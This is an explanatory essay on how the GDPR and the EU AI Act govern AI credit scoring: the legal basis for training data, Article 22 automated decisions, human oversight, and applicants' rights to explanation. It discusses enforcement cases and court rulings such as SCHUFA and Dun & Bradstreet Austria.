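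This conclusion is persuasive for a provider that wants to collect photos of faces to test a facial recognition system. It is less persuasive for other kinds of data, because Clearview processed biometric data to identify people who had no reason to expect it. The cases matter to the credit-scoring vendor mainly if it wants to infer borrowers' ethnicity from their social media profiles.

He wanted the legislators to set clear rules for collecting and using personal data to train AI, at least for high-risk systems. They banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, a practice resembling Clearview's, but otherwise left the collection and use of personal data for training to the GDPR.

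### Legitimate interest and the pending reform

The EDPB answered part of the question in December 2024, in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which the Irish authority had requested. It accepted that a company can develop and deploy a model on the basis of legitimate interest if three conditions are met. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on protective measures, such as removing identifiers or letting people opt out before training. The EDPB didn't analyse special category data in the opinion, so the hardest part of Barros Vale's problem remains unresolved.

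It also matters to the bank, because if a vendor trained its model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, a customer that deploys the model should have appropriately checked how the vendor developed it. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, but the EDPB requires case-by-case proof that nobody is likely to extract personal data from it. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find it unclear how companies should handle requests to see, correct or erase personal data that remain in a model.

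The Commission's proposal for the wider Digital Omnibus would state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI. It would keep the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exemption would cover special category data that remain in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A bias test differs because the vendor collects such data on purpose.

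The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the main idea. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick notes that many providers already rely on this basis, but its use has been legally contested. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change "digital expropriation" and sees massive loopholes for AI companies. The effect would depend on how strictly authorities apply the balancing test that the GDPR requires for legitimate interest. For a vendor that trains on old loan records, the new article would mainly make it legally safer to rely on legitimate interest, which vendors can already argue for. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

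## Automated decisions, transparency and human oversight

Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

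Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, or if the decision has only minor effects. Demetzou's third subject is the protection people still have in those cases.

### The argument of "The Thin Red Line"

Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Barros Vale (2023), in *The Thin Red Line*, conclude that a good deal of protection remains when automated systems fall short of the Article 22 threshold, because data protection authorities have used the GDPR's other principles, rights and duties against them. The article analyses European enforcement cases, then the general data protection laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. All but Colombia's have a specific provision on automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Paper, "The Thin Red Line …," Receives the Council of Europe's* (2023). All six cover automated processing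 whether or not a person is involved, and have strong transparency and fairness requirements.

In June 2023 the committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, gave the article its Stefano Rodotà Award for best academic article. The European part is probably stronger evidence than the comparison with other countries, because it covers what authorities did. The comparison appears to rest mainly on the text of those countries' laws, and authorities may not enforce a broad law.

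In a May 2022 case-law report written without Demetzou, her co-authors Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna concluded that the GDPR as a whole protects people even when Article 22 does not apply. The report, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* summarises, used more than 70 sources from 18 European Economic Area countries, the UK and the EDPS, including 19 court rulings. The 2023 article extends the argument beyond Europe, but it is unclear which parts are Demetzou's. The European cases described below come from the 2022 report, and the article probably draws on many of the same ones.

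### Budapest Bank and Foodinho

The Hungarian emotion-recognition case concerned Budapest Bank, which recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to choose whom to call back. The bank did not tell customers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. In its own impact assessment, the bank had found a high risk to their rights but offered no real measures to reduce it, according to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

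In February 2022 the Hungarian authority fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. It found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object, and data protection by design. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna explain in their report's *Conclusion* that the authority did not assess the system under Article 22 because it found that the software made no direct decisions. This strongly supports the thesis, because the authority acted against the system without needing Article 22.

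The second case supports it less directly. Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company partly owned by Glovo, scored its riders and gave those with higher scores priority in booking working hours. Another system, called Jarvis, allocated orders. In June 2021 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined the company €2.6 million, according to its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. Article 22 did apply here. The authority accepted that the automated decisions were necessary for the riders' contracts, but the company had given riders no way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision.

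Most of the breaches, however, concerned other parts of the GDPR. Foodinho had not told riders about the scoring, gave too many staff access to their data, kept the data too long and had not carried out a DPIA. The authority also ordered Foodinho to check regularly that the algorithms' results were fair and accurate. Barros Vale notes in the Future of Privacy Forum's companion post that Article 22(3) does not explicitly require such checks.

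The requirement for a legal ground can also decide a case. In several cases, schools' use of live facial recognition was unlawful because pupils could not freely consent to it. One authority allowed the technology, with safeguards, at a football stadium for reasons of substantial public interest.

These cases show what the GDPR can do outside Article 22, but not how often authorities overlook harmful systems. Barros Vale also acknowledged that people have less protection when Article 22 does not apply, because a company then does not have to offer human intervention or let them contest the result. An authority can fine a bank for an unfair scoring system, but the fine does not require the bank to have a rejected applicant's case reviewed again.

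### Human oversight and solely automated decisions

The 2022 post that Demetzou probably wrote covers this subject in one sentence, stating that the AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight "may draw parallels" with the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions (Article 22). Barros Vale, who analysed the subject in detail, asked whether a system that meets the Act's oversight requirement automatically falls outside Article 22, and answered "not necessarily".

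Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design systems that let people interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Whether people do so depends on the deployer. For example, a vendor's credit-scoring system might show a bank's loan officer the main reasons for each score and let her override it. If the bank expects her to clear 200 applications a day and she confirms every refusal without reading it, the vendor has complied with Article 14, but the bank is probably taking solely automated decisions.

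According to the EDPB, token gestures by a human do not take a decision outside Article 22. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, describe what courts and authorities examine instead:

- whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome
- the organisation's internal policies and procedures
- whether staff have learned what to consider besides the algorithm's recommendation.

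One of their examples is a Portuguese university that used software to monitor students during online exams. Barros Vale concludes from this and other cases that reviewers need both the power to make the final decision and clear instructions or training on when to follow the system and when not to.

He therefore proposed requiring deployers to inform their human decision-makers about the system's limits and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly meets this proposal by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

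This makes a purely formal review less likely, but overseeing a system is different from deciding each case. The bank could have a trained team that monitors error rates and can switch the system off, while refusals still go out to applicants without anyone reading them. That might satisfy the AI Act, but the bank would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Who must inform whom

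The AI Act will require the vendor to give the bank instructions for use (Article 13). It will also require the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them (Article 26(11)).

The GDPR already requires more than this. If the bank makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must tell applicants so in advance and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences (Articles 13 and 14). An applicant can also ask for her data and an explanation under Article 15. The explanation must deal with her own case, while the advance notice describes the system in general. In two Austrian decisions and one Icelandic decision, the authorities had already taken this view and ordered companies to disclose the input variables or parameters behind a credit or marketing score, how these affected the score, and why the person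 received it.

The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not require anyone to tell people that a high-risk system was assessing them. Barros Vale suggested adding a right to be told, especially when AI only supports a human decision. He pointed to a ruling by the Slovak Constitutional Court that people should know about the existence, scope and effects of state agencies' automated assessments. The legislators added Article 26(11), which requires notice but no explanation of the result.

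Most courts and authorities hold that the GDPR requires an explanation of the logic involved only for decisions under Article 22. The Austrian authority went further in a case about a marketing score. The GDPR's wording permits this reading, because it requires the information "at least" in Article 22 cases. But on the majority view, a bank whose loan officers actually make the decisions owes applicants much less explanation under the GDPR.

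Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions by a human, provided that they are based on the system's output. In other respects it is narrower than the GDPR right:

- It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and not those for critical infrastructure.
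- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

It also covers only AI. Cooper (2025) notes in *EU AI Act and GDPR* that automated processing can be as simple as a rule-based algorithm. A bank that automatically rejects applicants using a fixed points table may therefore owe them an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

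### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Since "The Thin Red Line" was published, the EU's Court of Justice has issued two rulings that strengthen Article 22 and the related right to an explanation. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. According to the IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a woman who had been denied credit asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

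In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe an explanation, and it might be unable to give one because the credit bureau is the party that knows how the score was calculated. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

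The SCHUFA ruling changed the legal background to the article's thesis. In 2022, Barros Vale wrote that courts and authorities had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. A score can now count as one even if someone at another company formally makes the final choice.

The ruling applies less directly to the bank and its vendor. SCHUFA calculated scores for lenders as a controller, whereas here the bank is normally the only controller at the scoring stage, so the gap that concerned the Court is less likely to arise. The main question is still whether the bank's loan officers are meaningfully involved. Officers who almost always follow the score would probably not count as a meaningful check.

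The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, was already pending when Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna published their report. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

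This confirms the approach of the earlier Austrian and Icelandic decisions, and therefore the article's emphasis on transparency. It is less relevant to protection outside Article 22, because the right to this explanation applies mainly to Article 22 decisions.

The two rulings make the thesis less necessary for credit scoring, because applicants can now rely on Article 22 more often, but they do not contradict it. Budapest Bank's callback list would probably still fall outside Article 22, since a customer service call hardly has a significant effect on anyone, and authorities would still need the rest of the GDPR to act against it.

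Authorities are also enforcing Article 22 itself more forcefully. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced an €824.99 million fine against Uber for suspending and closing drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement, and for not telling drivers enough about it (Cripps, *Uber's €825 million fine*, 2026). Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal, according to VinciWorks.

### The proposed change to Article 22

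In the wider Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The EDPB and the EDPS also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

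The bank currently has difficulty arguing that automated refusals are necessary when its loan officers could assess the applications. The change would make it easier for the bank to automate the first decision, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

The Council's first compromise draft appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Unless the Council restored it in the position agreed in October 2026, whether the change is adopted now depends largely on the Parliament. As of December 2026, Article 22 remains unchanged.

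### What a refused applicant can demand

Suppose the bank refuses a woman's application for a consumer loan after the vendor's system gives her a low score. She can direct the following demands to the bank:

| What she can demand | Law | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Her data, including the score, and the correction of errors | Articles 15 and 16 GDPR | Now |
| An explanation of how the system used her data | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Now, if the decision was solely automated |
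| Human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal | Article 22(3) GDPR | Now, if the decision was solely automated and the bank relies on a contract or consent |
| An explanation and a review, even if a loan officer took part | National law under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive | From 20 November 2026 |
| Notice that the bank uses a high-risk AI system | Article 26(11) AI Act | From 2 December 2027 |
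| An explanation of the system's role in the decision | Article 86 AI Act | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

The Consumer Credit Directive, which was still a proposal when FPF published its 2022 report, fills much of the gap that Barros Vale identified, at least for consumer loans. A borrower can ask for a review whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, so she does not have to prove that the loan officer merely followed the score. Article 86 will probably add little for these borrowers, because it applies only where other EU laws do not already provide an equivalent right. The date it starts to apply is also less certain than the others, because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the 2026 amendments delayed but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

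She might start by asking the bank for her data and an explanation. If the bank replies that an unpaid loan lowered her score, but she repaid that loan years ago, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new assessment. If the data are correct, she can still argue that the score misjudges her, for example because her income has risen since her last tax return.

She usually can't demand an explanation of the refusal from the vendor, although a vendor that hosts the system for the bank must help the bank answer her. She could demand one from the vendor directly if it calculated scores as a controller and sold them to several banks, as SCHUFA does, and the banks drew strongly on those scores.

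The bank can't refuse to explain merely because the vendor calls its model a trade secret. If she and the bank can't agree, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and she can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage.
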